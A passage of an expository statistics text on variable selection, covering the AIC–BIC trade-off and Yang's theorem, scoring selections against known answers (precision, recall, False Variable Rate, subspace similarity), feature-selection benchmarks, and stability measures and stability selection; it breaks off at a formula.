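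Adding an irrelevant input always improves the fit by some chance amount. In large samples, the improvement lowers −2 log L by 1 on average, and by more than 2 in about 16% of samples. AIC's penalty for an extra input is 2 at any sample size, so AIC keeps the irrelevant input about 16% of the time, however large the sample. BIC's penalty is 4.6 at 100 observations and 9.2 at 10,000, so BIC keeps it in 3.2% and 0.24% of samples. Song (2020), in *The AIC-BIC dilemma*, generated data from a cubic curve and used both criteria to choose among polynomials of degree one to five. With 50, 250 and 1,000 observations, AIC picked the cubic in 75%, 80% and 78% of 1,000 runs, and BIC in 92%, 98% and 98.5%.

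AIC has a compensating advantage over BIC. A method's worst case is the largest extra error it could have under any true coefficients that the candidate models allow. With a fixed number of inputs, no method's worst case can shrink faster than in proportion to 1/n. AIC's worst case shrinks at this rate, which makes it minimax-rate optimal, while BIC's shrinks more slowly.

### Yang's theorem

Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that if one candidate model is a special case of another, and a few mild technical conditions hold, no selection-consistent method can keep its worst-case extra error within a constant multiple of 1/n, where n is the sample size. For every such method, the worst-case extra error multiplied by n grows without limit as n increases.

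The simplest case compares a model with one input to a model with none. The noise variance is 1, and the input has mean zero and variance 1, so with n observations the standard error of the input's estimated coefficient is 1/√n. A selection method then keeps the input if its estimated coefficient is more than some threshold of t standard errors from zero. For the method to be consistent, the chance of keeping an irrelevant input must tend to zero as n grows, so t must grow without limit.

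Suppose the true coefficient is half the threshold, t/(2√n). When t is large, the estimate will almost always fall below the threshold, so the method drops the input and adds t²/(4n) to the error. Least squares with the input always included adds 1/n. The ratio of these extra errors is t²/4, which grows without limit as t increases.

The threshold is √2 standard errors for AIC and √(log n) standard errors for BIC. The table gives the chance of keeping an irrelevant input, and the worst-case extra error as a multiple of least squares' 1/n.

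| Observations | AIC keeps an irrelevant input | BIC keeps an irrelevant input | AIC, worst case | BIC, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 3.2% | 1.65 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 16% | 0.24% | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 16% | 0.02% | 1.65 | 7.7 |

The adaptive lasso has the same limit when it is tuned to be consistent. *Model Selection Techniques* (Ding, Tarokh and Yang, 2018) notes that for any consistent method, some coefficient is small enough for the method to omit but large enough that omitting it hurts prediction.

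### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible coefficients, and the worst coefficient changes with the sample size. If the true coefficient is nonzero and stays fixed while the sample grows, BIC eventually keeps the input almost always, and its extra error approaches that of least squares on the right model. If the input is irrelevant, BIC predicts better than least squares with the input included. So for any fixed true coefficient, selecting the right model and predicting well do not conflict in the long run, provided the right model is among the candidates.

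A method can also be asymptotically efficient, meaning that it does nearly as well as the best candidate, whether or not the right model is on the list. This is a weaker requirement than minimax-rate optimality. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) shows that an analyst who can tell from the data which situation applies can choose between AIC and BIC and be efficient in both. Ding and colleagues describe a single score with the same aim, the bridge criterion. It penalizes the first few coefficients heavily and later ones less and less, and is used to compare only models no larger than the one AIC picks.

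The bridge criterion was tested on simulated time series of 500 observations, where the task was to choose how many past values to use to predict the next one. Efficiency is the extra error of the best candidate divided by that of the chosen one, so 1 is perfect. When the true model used three past values, the average efficiency was 0.78 for AIC, 0.93 for the bridge criterion and 0.99 for BIC. When the true model was not among the candidates, it was 0.77 for AIC, 0.76 for the bridge criterion and 0.56 for BIC.

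The theorem applies only when a single selection has to be used both for reporting inputs and for prediction. An analyst can instead report the inputs that BIC selects and predict with the model that AIC selects.

The worst case is also small in absolute terms. At 10,000 observations, BIC's worst-case extra error is 0.0005 when the noise variance is 1.

Casella and Consonni (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, go further and argue that the conflict should be disregarded. Yang's proof needs a coefficient that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, slowly enough to matter but fast enough to stay under the method's threshold. They call such sequences of coefficients extreme, "even pathological", and show that without them a method can be both consistent and minimax-rate optimal. If the coefficient instead stays above the threshold by any fixed proportion, the method selects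 the input with probability tending to one and the conflict disappears.

This is a fair objection to the theorem as a statement about growing samples, since real effects don't shrink as researchers collect more data. It is less convincing for an analyst with one sample. With 10,000 observations, BIC does worst when a coefficient is about 0.029, or 2.9 standard errors, and some effects in much of genetics may well be about that size. Ding, Tarokh and Yang take a middle view, although Yang proved the theorem. They think the worst case deserves consideration, but that giving it too much weight would force analysts to keep inputs of little use and give up models simple enough to interpret. They prefer BIC when researchers must decide which genes to study in costly experiments.

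### When accurate prediction needs irrelevant inputs

AIC has a lower worst-case prediction error than BIC because it drops fewer weak inputs, but it also keeps some irrelevant ones. *On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables* (Helmbold and Long, 2012) describes an extreme case of this trade-off.

The task is to predict which of two equally likely classes a case belongs to, from a large number of yes/no inputs. Each relevant input agrees with the class with probability 1/2 + γ, where γ is small, and each irrelevant input agrees half the time. Given the class, all the inputs are independent of one another. The classifier takes a majority vote. If k of its n voters are relevant, its error is at most

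exp(−2γ²k²/n)

The number of relevant voters is squared in this formula, while adding irrelevant voters only raises n. With γ = 0.1, a hundred relevant inputs voting alone favor the right class by 20 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. A thousand relevant inputs voting together with 9,000 irrelevant ones favor it by 200 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 100. Both votes are wrong in about 2% of cases, although 90% of the voters in the second are irrelevant.

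An analyst who doesn't know which inputs are relevant has to judge from the training data. Helmbold and Long simulated 100 training cases with 100,000 inputs, of which 1,000 were relevant with γ = 0.1. Half of the relevant inputs agreed with the class 60% of the time, and the other half disagreed 60% of the time. The classifier gave a vote to each input that agreed with the class in enough training cases, and a reversed vote to each input that disagreed in as many. In all three runs, the most accurate model was over 90% accurate, and most of its inputs were irrelevant. Models with less than 25% irrelevant inputs were far less accurate.

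A calculation for the same set-up gives these approximate averages:

| Training cases an input must match (of 100) | Relevant inputs admitted | Irrelevant inputs admitted | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 25 | 8 | 81% |
| 64 | 239 | 657 | 95% |
| 60 | 543 | 5,630 | 92% |
| 51 | 973 | 91,100 | 74% |

A relevant input matches 60 training cases on average and an irrelevant one 50, each with a standard deviation of 5. Because there are 99 times as many irrelevant inputs, a threshold strict enough to keep them in the minority (67 or more) also excludes over 90% of the relevant ones. The 25 relevant inputs that pass the strictest threshold are too few to vote accurately. Irrelevant inputs still do harm, since the model that admits almost every input is the least accurate (last row). The most accurate model uses a threshold between these extremes, and nearly three quarters of its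 inputs are irrelevant.

Helmbold and Long proved that no learning algorithm, including weighted votes with a lasso-type penalty, can avoid this trade-off. They let γ shrink towards zero while the number of relevant inputs and the ratio of all inputs to relevant ones grow at suitable rates, with about 7/γ² training cases. In this limit, the error of a vote that admits inputs generously tends to zero, and so does the share of its inputs that are relevant. But if a method guarantees that on average at least a share s of the inputs it uses are relevant, its error cannot fall below s/4, which is 12.5% when at least half must be relevant. Helmbold and Long conclude that this result runs against the appealing idea that accurate prediction "validates" the inputs a model uses.

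The result depends on having few training cases. With 1,000 cases instead of 100, an analyst who requires a match in 560 of them would admit about 995 of the relevant inputs and only 17 irrelevant ones, and the vote would almost never be wrong. The result also depends on having many weak relevant inputs. If a handful of strong inputs carry the signal, an analyst can pick them out even from a small sample.

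Irrelevant inputs do little damage in the vote when they are independent, because their errors mostly cancel. Copies of one input all make the same errors, which don't cancel. In the vote of 1,000 relevant and 9,000 irrelevant inputs, suppose that 200 of the irrelevant ones are copies of a single coin flip. Half the time they add 200 votes to the correct side's lead, and half the time they subtract 200, which wipes out the average lead. The error rises from 2% to about 25%. Helmbold and Long prove a weaker guarantee when each input depends on at most r others, with the exponent in the error formula divided by r + 1. With blocks of 50 correlated genes, the vote would need about seven times as many relevant inputs, among the same total number, to keep the same exponent.

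## Scoring a selection when the right answer is known

A fair test of a selection method needs cases where the relevant inputs are known in advance, because prediction error can't show whether a selection is right. Researchers compare the method's selection with the known answer. This works well except when the method selects a near-copy of a relevant input, because researchers disagree about whether that is a mistake.

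### Where the right answer comes from

In a full simulation, the researcher makes up the inputs, their correlations, the coefficients and the noise. The researcher can then repeat the simulation thousands of times and change one thing at a time, but the results hold only for the patterns tried. For example, Kumar, Bhattacharyya and Bouchard (2021) simulated 80 correlation patterns in *Numerical Characterization of Support Recovery in Sparse Regression with Correlated Design*. In every pattern, the correlations form blocks, fade with the distance between inputs, or mix the two, but correlations in real data can be much less regular.

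A researcher can also keep real inputs and simulate only the outcome. With the gene activities of a few hundred tumours, for example, they could pick ten genes and compute an invented marker from them, with added noise. The correlations are then real, and the researcher still knows which inputs are relevant. But because the outcome is built only from measured inputs, this test cannot reproduce Lab B's mistake of not measuring gene A. The result also depends on which inputs the researcher makes relevant and on the signs of their coefficients. In Zhao and Yu's three-input example, changing one sign decided whether the lasso could succeed, so a careful researcher repeats the test with many random choices of inputs and signs.

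The remaining option keeps both the inputs and the outcome real and adds columns of random numbers. Any random column that a method selects is certainly a mistake. But the test doesn't show which of the original inputs are relevant, and random columns are much easier to reject than proxies because they are unrelated to everything else.

### Precision, recall and related scores

Precision is the share of selected inputs that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant inputs that the method selected. The false discovery proportion is one minus precision. Its average over repeated samples is the false discovery rate. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

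F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score equals twice the number of relevant inputs selected, divided by the number selected plus the number relevant. Exact recovery, the strictest score, requires the selection to contain all the relevant inputs and no others.

Suppose there are ten candidate inputs and x₁ to x₄ are the relevant ones.

| Selection | Precision | Recall | False discovery proportion | F1 | Exact recovery |
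|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₅, x₆ | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.67 | no |
| x₁ only | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.40 | no |
| all ten | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.57 | no |
| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | yes |

Neither precision nor recall is enough alone, because a method can score high on precision by selecting almost nothing and high on recall by selecting everything. Precision is also undefined for an empty selection, since it would mean dividing zero by zero, so each study has to set its own rule for that case.

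Some studies report the false positive rate, the share of irrelevant inputs that the method selected. This rate can be reassuringly low when most candidates are irrelevant. In the earlier example, with ten relevant inputs out of 500, the lasso with the lowest error selected all ten and 42 irrelevant ones. Its false positive rate is 42/490, or 9%, but 81% of its selected inputs are irrelevant and its F1 is only 0.32. The larger penalty of 0.101 has an F1 of about 0.97, although its extra error was more than twice as high.

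### Is a near-copy a mistake?

*False Variable Selection Rates in Regression* (G'Sell, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2013) gives an example with eight genes. Genes A and B₁ affect the outcome. Genes B₂ and B₃ are near-copies of B₁, genes C₁, C₂ and C₃ are near-copies of one another, and gene D has no near-copies. Suppose a method selects A and B₂. Under strict counting, where an input is correct only if it has a nonzero coefficient in the full model, B₂ is a mistake, even though nobody could have told it from B₁ in a small sample.

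The most lenient rule counts any input correlated with the outcome as correct. All three B genes then pass, and a method that selects them all gets full credit for each, even though they carry the same information.

Credit by group is stricter. It counts the first gene selected from a relevant group as correct and any further gene from that group as false. Zhang, Bien and Taeb use this idea in their theory, and call all selections with exactly one input from each relevant group, and none from the other groups, "equally good models". But someone has to define the groups, and real correlations of 0.6 or 0.7 don't make it clear whether two inputs belong together. When Zhang, Bien and Taeb tested a group-based method, they used validation error to choose the cut-off for forming groups, which brings prediction back into the scoring.

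G'Sell and colleagues proposed the False Variable Rate to avoid having to group inputs. They find the best prediction of the true model's noise-free outcome from the selected inputs alone, and count a selected input as false if its coefficient in that prediction is zero. The false variable proportion is the share of false inputs in one selection, and the False Variable Rate is its average over repeated samples. If the selection is A and B₂, then B₂ counts as correct because it stands in for the missing B₁ and gets a nonzero coefficient. If B₁ is also selected, the coefficient of B₂ falls to zero and B₂ becomes false.

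The rule therefore counts an input as correct if it adds information to the other *selected* inputs, whereas strict counting requires it to add information to all the other *measured* inputs. G'Sell and colleagues give an example with two inputs that each capture part of the signal, so both are correct under strict counting. If the researcher also measures a third input that captures all of the signal, the false discovery proportion of the original two rises from 0 to 1, even if no method selects the third. G'Sell and colleagues see this as a defect, especially in gene studies, where the list of measured genes often depends on which chip was convenient. For someone looking for a drug target, it is an advantage, because measuring gene A shows that gene B was a proxy, and the score should reflect that.

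They also ran a simulation with 50 observations of 20 pairs of inputs. The two inputs in each pair had a correlation of 0.95, and ten of the pairs contained one relevant input. They used stepwise selection, which adds inputs one at a time, choosing whichever improves the fit most. For the first ten inputs selected, the strict false discovery rate was about 40%, while the False Variable Rate was almost zero. The method had found the right ten pairs but picked the wrong input in about four of them. Reporting both rates is more useful than choosing one, because both are needed to see this.

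Zhang and colleagues point out that the False Variable Rate has its own weakness. Suppose x₁ is the only relevant input and a method instead selects x₂, which has a correlation of 0.05 with x₁. The best coefficient for x₂ is small but not zero, so the False Variable Rate counts x₂ as correct, although it explains only 0.25% of the variation in x₁. G'Sell and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. For randomly drawn inputs, they base the rule on correlations in the population, so chance correlations in a sample don't count, but a real correlation still does, however small.

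### Partial credit

Zhang and colleagues replace the yes-or-no decision with a continuous measure of how similar two selections are. For each selection, consider all the predictions that a linear model could make from its inputs. In geometric terms, these predictions form a subspace. The similarity of two selections is

τ(S₁, S₂) = trace(P₁P₂)

where P₁ is the matrix that turns any outcome into its least-squares fitted values from the inputs in S₁, P₂ does the same for S₂, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each selection has one input, the similarity is the square of their correlation. If all the inputs are uncorrelated, it is the number of inputs that the two selections share. It can't exceed the size of the smaller selection.

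For the breast cancer genes described earlier, with pair correlations of 0.974 and 0.994, the selection of H3F3A and IL1RN has a strict overlap of 0 of 2 with that of EIF5B and IAPP. If the pairs are otherwise uncorrelated, the similarity is

0.974² + 0.994² = 0.949 + 0.988 = 1.94

out of a possible 2. When one of the selections is the known right answer, Zhang and colleagues call the similarity the amount of true positives. The rest of the selection's size is the amount of false positives, which here is 0.06.

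The table shows the number of false selections under each rule for three selections from the eight-gene example, where correlations are 0.95 within groups and 0 between groups.

| Rule | A, B₂ | A, B₂, C₁ | A, B₁, B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated with the outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strict counting | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Credit by group | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| False Variable Rate (as a count) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Subspace similarity | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1 |

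Similarity also accounts for substitutions that grouping inputs would miss. In one simulation by Zhang and colleagues, an input is the sum of four independent relevant inputs plus a little noise. Its correlation with each of them is only 0.5, so no sensible cut-off would group them. Yet a selection that uses the sum in place of one of the four predicts almost as well as the right selection, and its similarity to the right selection is 3.99 out of 4.

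A selection can have a high similarity and still not answer a researcher's question. Gene B has a correlation of 0.99 with gene A, so Lab B's selection has 0.98 true positives and 0.02 false positives, yet a drug that blocks gene B still does nothing. The extra error of Lab B's model is also 0.02, because replacing gene A with gene B adds β²(1 − ρ²) to the error, and the amount of false positives is the same expression without the β². The similarity is therefore close to a measure of prediction, except that it weights strong and weak inputs equally. It is a good test of whether two models are interchangeable for prediction under the present correlations. If the correlation between the two genes fell to 0.5, Lab B's true positives would fall from 0.98 to 0.25.

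The similarity also works only when there are many more observations than selected inputs. In a sample of n, two unrelated selections of sizes k₁ and k₂ have an average similarity of k₁k₂/(n − 1) by chance. With 189 patients, as in the breast cancer data, two unrelated sets of 50 genes would share about 13 "true positives".

G'Sell and colleagues think the False Variable Rate fits most studies, particularly those that screen many candidates. They accept strict counting for a scientist who has chosen the candidate inputs carefully and would rather select neither of two indistinguishable inputs than guess between them. Strict counting is also the only one of these rules that would reveal that a drug company had the wrong gene.

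### Equal test error, different selections

Zhang and colleagues measured prediction and selection on the same simulated data. Of the 200 inputs, 17 were relevant: three had two noisy copies each, nine came in blocks together with their sum, and five had weak effects. They divided 600 observations equally among selecting inputs, estimating coefficients and tuning, and measured the test error on 500 more. The methods included the lasso, a best-subset method that limits the number of inputs without shrinking their coefficients, and versions of both that rerun the selection on many subsamples and keep what recurs. Each method used the selection size that gave it the lowest test error. The table shows averages over 500 repetitions, with positives measured by subspace similarity.

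| Method | Test error | True positives (of 17) | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.19 | 12.8 | 4.5 |
| Lasso, subsampled (subspace version) | 0.19 | 12.3 | 0.9 |
| Best subset | 0.19 | 12.1 | 0.8 |
| Best subset, subsampled (subspace version) | 0.19 | 11.5 | 0.08 |
| Best subset, subsampled (ordinary version) | 0.34 | 9.9 | 0.02 |

(The test error must leave out the noise, which alone has a variance of 2.25.)

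The first four methods have the same test error to two decimals, but the lasso has more than 50 times as many false positives as the subsampled best-subset method. Someone choosing among the four by test error would have no reason to avoid the lasso. The method with the fewest false positives has the highest error, because it also misses more of the relevant inputs. Swaps between near-copies don't explain the false positives, since the similarity measure gives a near-copy most of the credit.

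### Correlation loses relevant inputs, tuning adds irrelevant ones

Kumar and colleagues ran a far larger simulation, with 500 inputs, of which between 2.5% and 100% were relevant, and between 1,000 and 8,000 observations. They combined five estimators with five rules for choosing the penalty and ran over 28 million fits, which took more than a million hours of computing. One rule was five-fold cross-validation, which chose the penalty that gave the best predictions. Their "selection accuracy", which equals the F1 score, is one minus the ratio of wrong decisions (inputs wrongly selected or wrongly left out) to the number of selected inputs plus the number of relevant inputs.

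Kumar and colleagues compared each method with an oracle, which uses the right answer to pick the penalty with the highest selection accuracy. They added up how far each method fell short of the best oracle result. The table shows this shortfall for models with few relevant inputs, under the best conditions in the study (8,000 observations and a signal ten times as strong as the noise). Lower is better.

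| Estimator | Cross-validation | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 35.2 | 18.4 |
| Elastic net | 33.1 | 25.1 |
| MCP | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| SCAD | 9.4 | 0.8 |

The elastic net adds a ridge penalty to the lasso's. SCAD and MCP penalise small coefficients as the lasso does, but the penalty levels off as a coefficient grows, so they barely shrink large ones. They do much better than the lasso under cross-validation, which fits the explanation that shrinkage makes the tuned lasso admit irrelevant inputs. BIC still did better than cross-validation for every estimator in the table.

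BIC's advantage depends on few inputs being relevant. When most are relevant, a strict rule like BIC mainly discards relevant ones. Across the whole range, with 2,000 observations and a signal only as strong as the noise, the elastic net's shortfall was 15.3 with cross-validation and 26.1 with BIC.

Kumar and colleagues also measured how hard each problem was with a number they call α. With one relevant input and one proxy, it is

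α = β²(1 − ρ²)/σ²

which is the cost of exchanging one for the other, divided by the noise variance. The general version takes the weakest relevant coefficient and the worst rival selection of the same size. (They used a lower bound for the part that depends on the correlations.) As α fell, methods at first missed few relevant inputs, then suddenly missed many more. For a given distribution of coefficients, this happened at about the same α for almost all combinations of estimator and tuning rule. The false positive rate, however, hardly changed with α, and depended mainly on the estimator and the tuning rule.

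In this study, correlation determined how many relevant inputs a method lost, and the choice of method determined how many irrelevant ones it added. Better tuning can therefore help exclude irrelevant inputs, but recovering relevant inputs lost to correlation requires more data or less correlated data.

Irrelevant inputs can have small coefficients, as in the earlier example, where the typical one was 0.01. Kumar and colleagues found that small coefficients are usually enough to identify irrelevant inputs when correlations are low. But when many inputs were relevant and strongly correlated, and the data were noisy or scarce, the average irrelevant coefficient could be five to ten times the average size of the true coefficients.

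### More data does not rescue the cross-validated lasso

Xu, Ferreira and Tegge (2025), in *What is in the model?*, compared selection rules on simulated data with 50 to 6,400 observations and correlations between inputs from 0 to 0.9. They generated 100 datasets for each setting. The smaller problem had six inputs, three of them relevant with a coefficient of 1, so they could try all 64 possible selections. The table gives the approximate limits that the methods approached as the sample grew.

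| Method | Exact recovery | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| BIC, all 64 selections | 1.0 | 0 |
| Lasso path, BIC | 1.0 | 0 |
| Stepwise search, AIC or BIC | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| AIC, all 64 selections | 0.69 | 0.1 |
| Lasso, lowest cross-validation error | 0.23 | 0.3 |

Half of the inputs are relevant, so selecting every input would give a false discovery rate of 0.5. A rate of 0.3 with full recall means that the lasso selected more than one of the three irrelevant inputs on average. More observations didn't help, as the proof by Leng and colleagues implies.

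With 50 inputs, 25 of them relevant, the cross-validated lasso almost never recovered the exact set, and its false discovery rate again stayed at 0.3 or above. A rate of 0.3 means selecting about 11 irrelevant inputs alongside the 25 relevant ones. BIC combined with a genetic algorithm, which searches by repeatedly mixing and altering good selections, approached perfect recovery, but it needed about 3,200 observations even with large effects and no correlation. BIC applied to the lasso's candidate models did well when correlations were low and much worse when they were high, as expected from the irrepresentable condition.

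The cross-validated lasso had the highest recall in small samples, which supports using it as a first filter. Xu and colleagues did not report prediction errors, so their study shows how poorly tuning for prediction can select features, but not how much predictive accuracy was lost with the stricter rules.

### Real data with added noise

*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, October 2026) is a much broader benchmark. It tested 15 methods, including random choice as a baseline, on 71 real datasets. Each method selected a fixed number of inputs, and five kinds of model then made predictions from them. With five selection sizes and three random seeds, this gave 79,875 runs. The benchmark scores predictive performance, running time, stability (whether a selection repeats on resampled data) and validity separately.

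To measure validity, Schäfer and colleagues added columns of normally distributed random numbers to each dataset, equal to 50%, 75% or 100% of the original number of inputs. The validity score is the share of selected inputs that are original. Choosing inputs at random scores about 0.67 on average when there are half as many random columns as original inputs.

Schäfer and colleagues found that strong methods "do not necessarily select informative features". The inputs ranked highest by CART, a single decision tree, and by a random forest gave the best predictions, but neither method ranked among the best on validity. The F-test, which scores each input by its own relationship with the outcome, ranked highest on validity and was very fast. Only the F-test and mutual information did well on both prediction and validity. They recommend the F-test to people who care most about interpretation.

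That recommendation is doubtful when inputs are correlated. Since the added columns are unrelated to everything, a method can reject them just by checking whether each input is related to the outcome, which is all the F-test does. The F-test would rank gene B very highly because its correlation with the marker is 0.70, and the validity score would count gene B as correct because it is an original input. In effect, the benchmark uses the most lenient rule for near-copies, and it also counts original inputs unrelated to the outcome as correct. The F-test would miss both coins in the example from Candès and colleagues, where only the combination matters.

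The Markov blanket method had the opposite problem. It is designed to drop inputs that add nothing once others are known, which is close to the strict definition of relevance, but its validity was lower than that of random choice. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that it removes redundant inputs, which are common in real data. Because it still had to return a fixed number of inputs, it may have filled the remaining places with noise. They acknowledge that independent noise is simpler than what occurs in practice, and that fixing the number of inputs can understate the performance of methods that normally choose how many to return. They gave each method an hour per selection and replaced unfinished selections with random ones, which affected up to 47% of one slow method's runs.

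A harder version of the test would add noisy copies of the original inputs as well as pure noise. A noisy copy is irrelevant by construction, because it gives no new information once the original is known. But it is correlated with the outcome whenever the original is, so the F-test could not easily reject it.

### Evaluation by accuracy alone

Most benchmarks of feature selection don't measure whether methods select informative inputs. Of the 20 earlier benchmarks that Schäfer and colleagues list, published between 1997 and 2026, only five did.

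The software researchers use for such comparisons has the same gap. *FSEVAL* (Rajabinasab and Zimek, 2026) presents a toolbox meant to standardise the evaluation of feature selection, and notes that researchers most often judge a selection by how well it serves a later task, such as classification. The toolbox's built-in measures follow this practice. They include classification accuracy, how well clusters in the reduced data match known labels, and a comparison of the main directions of variation before and after selection. The stability score is also calculated from the performance measures. None of the built-in measures compares a selection with a known answer.

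The example code that Rajabinasab and Zimek provide runs on gene data from colon, leukaemia and prostate cancer studies. Nobody knows which genes are relevant in such data, so ranking methods by accuracy is weak evidence of which one finds them. The toolbox accepts user-written measures, so a researcher could simulate an outcome from the same gene data and measure each method's precision and recall in selecting the genes used to simulate it.

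## Checking whether a selection repeats on new samples

Precision and recall require a known answer, which nobody has for the genes behind breast cancer relapse. Researchers can still check a method's stability, meaning how consistently it selects the same inputs across samples of the same kind. If two samples give different selections, at most one selection can be exactly right, so instability is a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

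Few researchers can repeat a whole study, so they usually simulate new samples from the data they have. The bootstrap draws as many observations as the original sample contains, with replacement, so some observations appear several times and others not at all. Another method draws random halves of the sample. Rerunning the selection on these samples shows how much it depends on which patients happened to enter the study, but not what would happen at another hospital with different equipment.

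### A measure that corrects for chance

*On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) found at least 15 published measures of stability. With so many available, a researcher may choose the one that makes a favoured method look most stable. The paper lists five properties that a good measure needs and proves that none of the 15 has all of them. For example, a measure should work when selections differ in size, as lasso selections do, and it should give random selections the same average score however many inputs they contain.

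Their own measure has all five properties. Suppose a method runs M times on p candidate inputs and selects input j in a share fⱼ of the runs. The variance of that choice between runs is

sⱼ² = M/(M − 1) × fⱼ(1 − fⱼ)

This is zero if the method always or never selects the input, and largest if it selects the input half the time. With k̄ as the average number of inputs selected per run, the stability is

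Φ = 1 − [(1/p) Σⱼ sⱼ²] / [(k̄/p)(1 − k̄/p)]

The denominator is the average variance expected if every run chose its inputs at random, so identical selections give Φ = 1 and random ones give 0 on average.

The table shows three made-up methods, each run four times on ten inputs. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are near-copies of each other, as are x₃ and x₄, and x₅ and x₆.

| | Method P | Method Q | Method R |
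|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | x₁, x₃, x₅ | x₁, x₃, x₅ | all but x₁, x₂ |
| Run 2 | x₁, x₃, x₅ | x₂, x₄, x₆ | all but x₃, x₄ |
| Run 3 | x₁, x₃, x₇ | x₁, x₃, x₅ | all but x₅, x₆ |
| Run 4 | x₁, x₃, x₅ | x₂, x₄, x₆ | all but x₇, x₈ |
| Average overlap of two runs | 2.5 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 6 of 8 |
| Overlap expected by chance | 0.9 of 3 | 0.9 of 3 | 6.4 of 8 |
| Stability Φ | 0.76 | 0.05 | −0.25 |

For method P, only the selection of x₅ and x₇ varies between runs, and each has a variance of 4/3 × 3/16 = 0.25. The average variance over the ten inputs is 0.05, the denominator is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and Φ is 1 − 0.05/0.21 = 0.76.

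Without a correction for chance, a method could look stable just because it selects many inputs. Two runs of method R share 75% of their inputs, almost as much as the 83% for method P. But two random selections of eight inputs out of ten share 80% on average, so method R's runs overlap less than random selections would.

When every selection has the same size k, Φ equals the average number of features two selections share minus k²/p, divided by k − k²/p, where p is the total number of features and k²/p is the overlap expected by chance. Two of Bensmail's refits of the radiation analysis shared about nine of their top 50 genes, out of 22,835. The overlap expected by chance is 0.1 genes, so Φ is about 0.18.

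Nogueira and colleagues suggest treating values of their stability measure below 0.40 as poor and values above 0.75 as excellent. The scale comes from research on agreement between raters, such as doctors who sort the same patients into categories. Their measure equals Fleiss' kappa, a standard statistic from that field, if each run counts as a doctor who sorts inputs into "selected" and "not selected". Because of this equivalence, researchers can also calculate approximate confidence intervals and test whether one method is more stable than another.

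### Stability selection

Researchers can also use repetition to choose the inputs. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed a procedure that works with the lasso or almost any other selection method:

1. Draw a random half of the observations, without replacement.
2. Run the method on that half and record which inputs it selects.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep every input that the method selected in at least a share π of the halves.

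In "Stability Selection", Meinshausen and Bühlmann keep an input if the share of subsamples in which it is selected reaches a threshold. They found that thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 tend to give similar results. With more inputs than observations, stability selection takes about three times as long as tenfold cross-validation.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann illustrated stability selection with the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2. They shuffled all but six of the genes between samples, so that the shuffled genes could have no connection with vitamin production. The cross-validated lasso still selected 14 shuffled genes. When they instead ranked the genes by how often the lasso selected them across random halves of the samples, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out clearly.

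Meinshausen and Bühlmann also proved a limit on the number of mistakes. If the method selects q inputs on average from a half-sample, the expected number of irrelevant inputs in the final selection is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p)

The limit comes from splitting the sample at random into two halves. Under assumptions described below, the method selects any given irrelevant input from one half with probability at most q/p. The halves contain different observations, so it selects that input from both with probability at most (q/p)². An input selected in a share π of all half-samples must be selected from both halves in at least a share 2π − 1 of the splits. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level. For an irrelevant input, the share of splits in which it is selected from both halves averages at most (q/p)²,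 so the input passes the threshold with probability at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1). Adding this up over p inputs gives the limit.

With 1,000 inputs and 50 selected per half-sample, the limit on expected mistakes is 12.5 at a threshold of 0.6 and 3.1 at 0.9. Lowering the limit to one mistake at 0.9 requires a penalty that selects only about 28 inputs per half-sample.

The proof needs two assumptions. The first, that the method does no worse than random guessing, is mild. The second is that the irrelevant inputs are exchangeable, meaning that any of them could swap places without changing the odds of a selection. This assumption fails for the inputs that cause the most trouble, because the lasso selects a proxy far more often than a column of pure noise. Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit that it is stronger than they would like. They tested the limit on two real sets of inputs with simulated outcomes,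 where the assumption probably failed, and the limit still held up well. Stability selection also made far fewer mistakes than the cross-validated lasso and found nearly as many relevant inputs.

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions. Their version repeatedly splits the data into two halves and runs the method on both, and they recommend 50 splits. The limit then holds for any method and any data, but it applies to the number of selected inputs that the underlying method would rarely select from a half-sample, rather than the number of irrelevant ones. "Rarely" usually means less often than the average input. The limit therefore does not cover a proxy that the lasso selects from 70% of half-samples.

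They also showed that the original limit is often too cautious. If the selection frequencies of the rarely selected inputs follow a reasonably smooth distribution, as they did in the simulations, a lower threshold gives the same protection. They compared the two formulas on data from 40 colon tumours and 22 normal tissue samples, allowing at most 0.5 rarely selected genes on average. In one setting, they selected an average of 1.1 genes with the original formula, and a classifier using those genes was wrong on about 22% of test samples. With the sharper formula, they selected an average of 5.1 genes, and the classifier was wrong on about 16%. Calling every sample a tumour would be wrong 33% of the time.

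### Near-copies split the vote

In Shah and Samworth's simulations, the procedure lost some power when neighbouring inputs had correlations of 0.75 or more. The main reason is known as vote splitting. If two inputs carry the same information and the method needs only one, it selects one in some half-samples and the other in the rest, so it may select neither often enough to pass the threshold. This can happen to genes A and B in a study of 200 patients, where gene A fits better than gene B in about 76% of half-samples on average. If the method selects only the better-fitting gene in each half-sample, the procedure would often select neither at a threshold of 0.8, though one of them raises the marker.

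Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved that this happens with the lasso in a simple setting. The outcome is

y = βz + x₃ + noise

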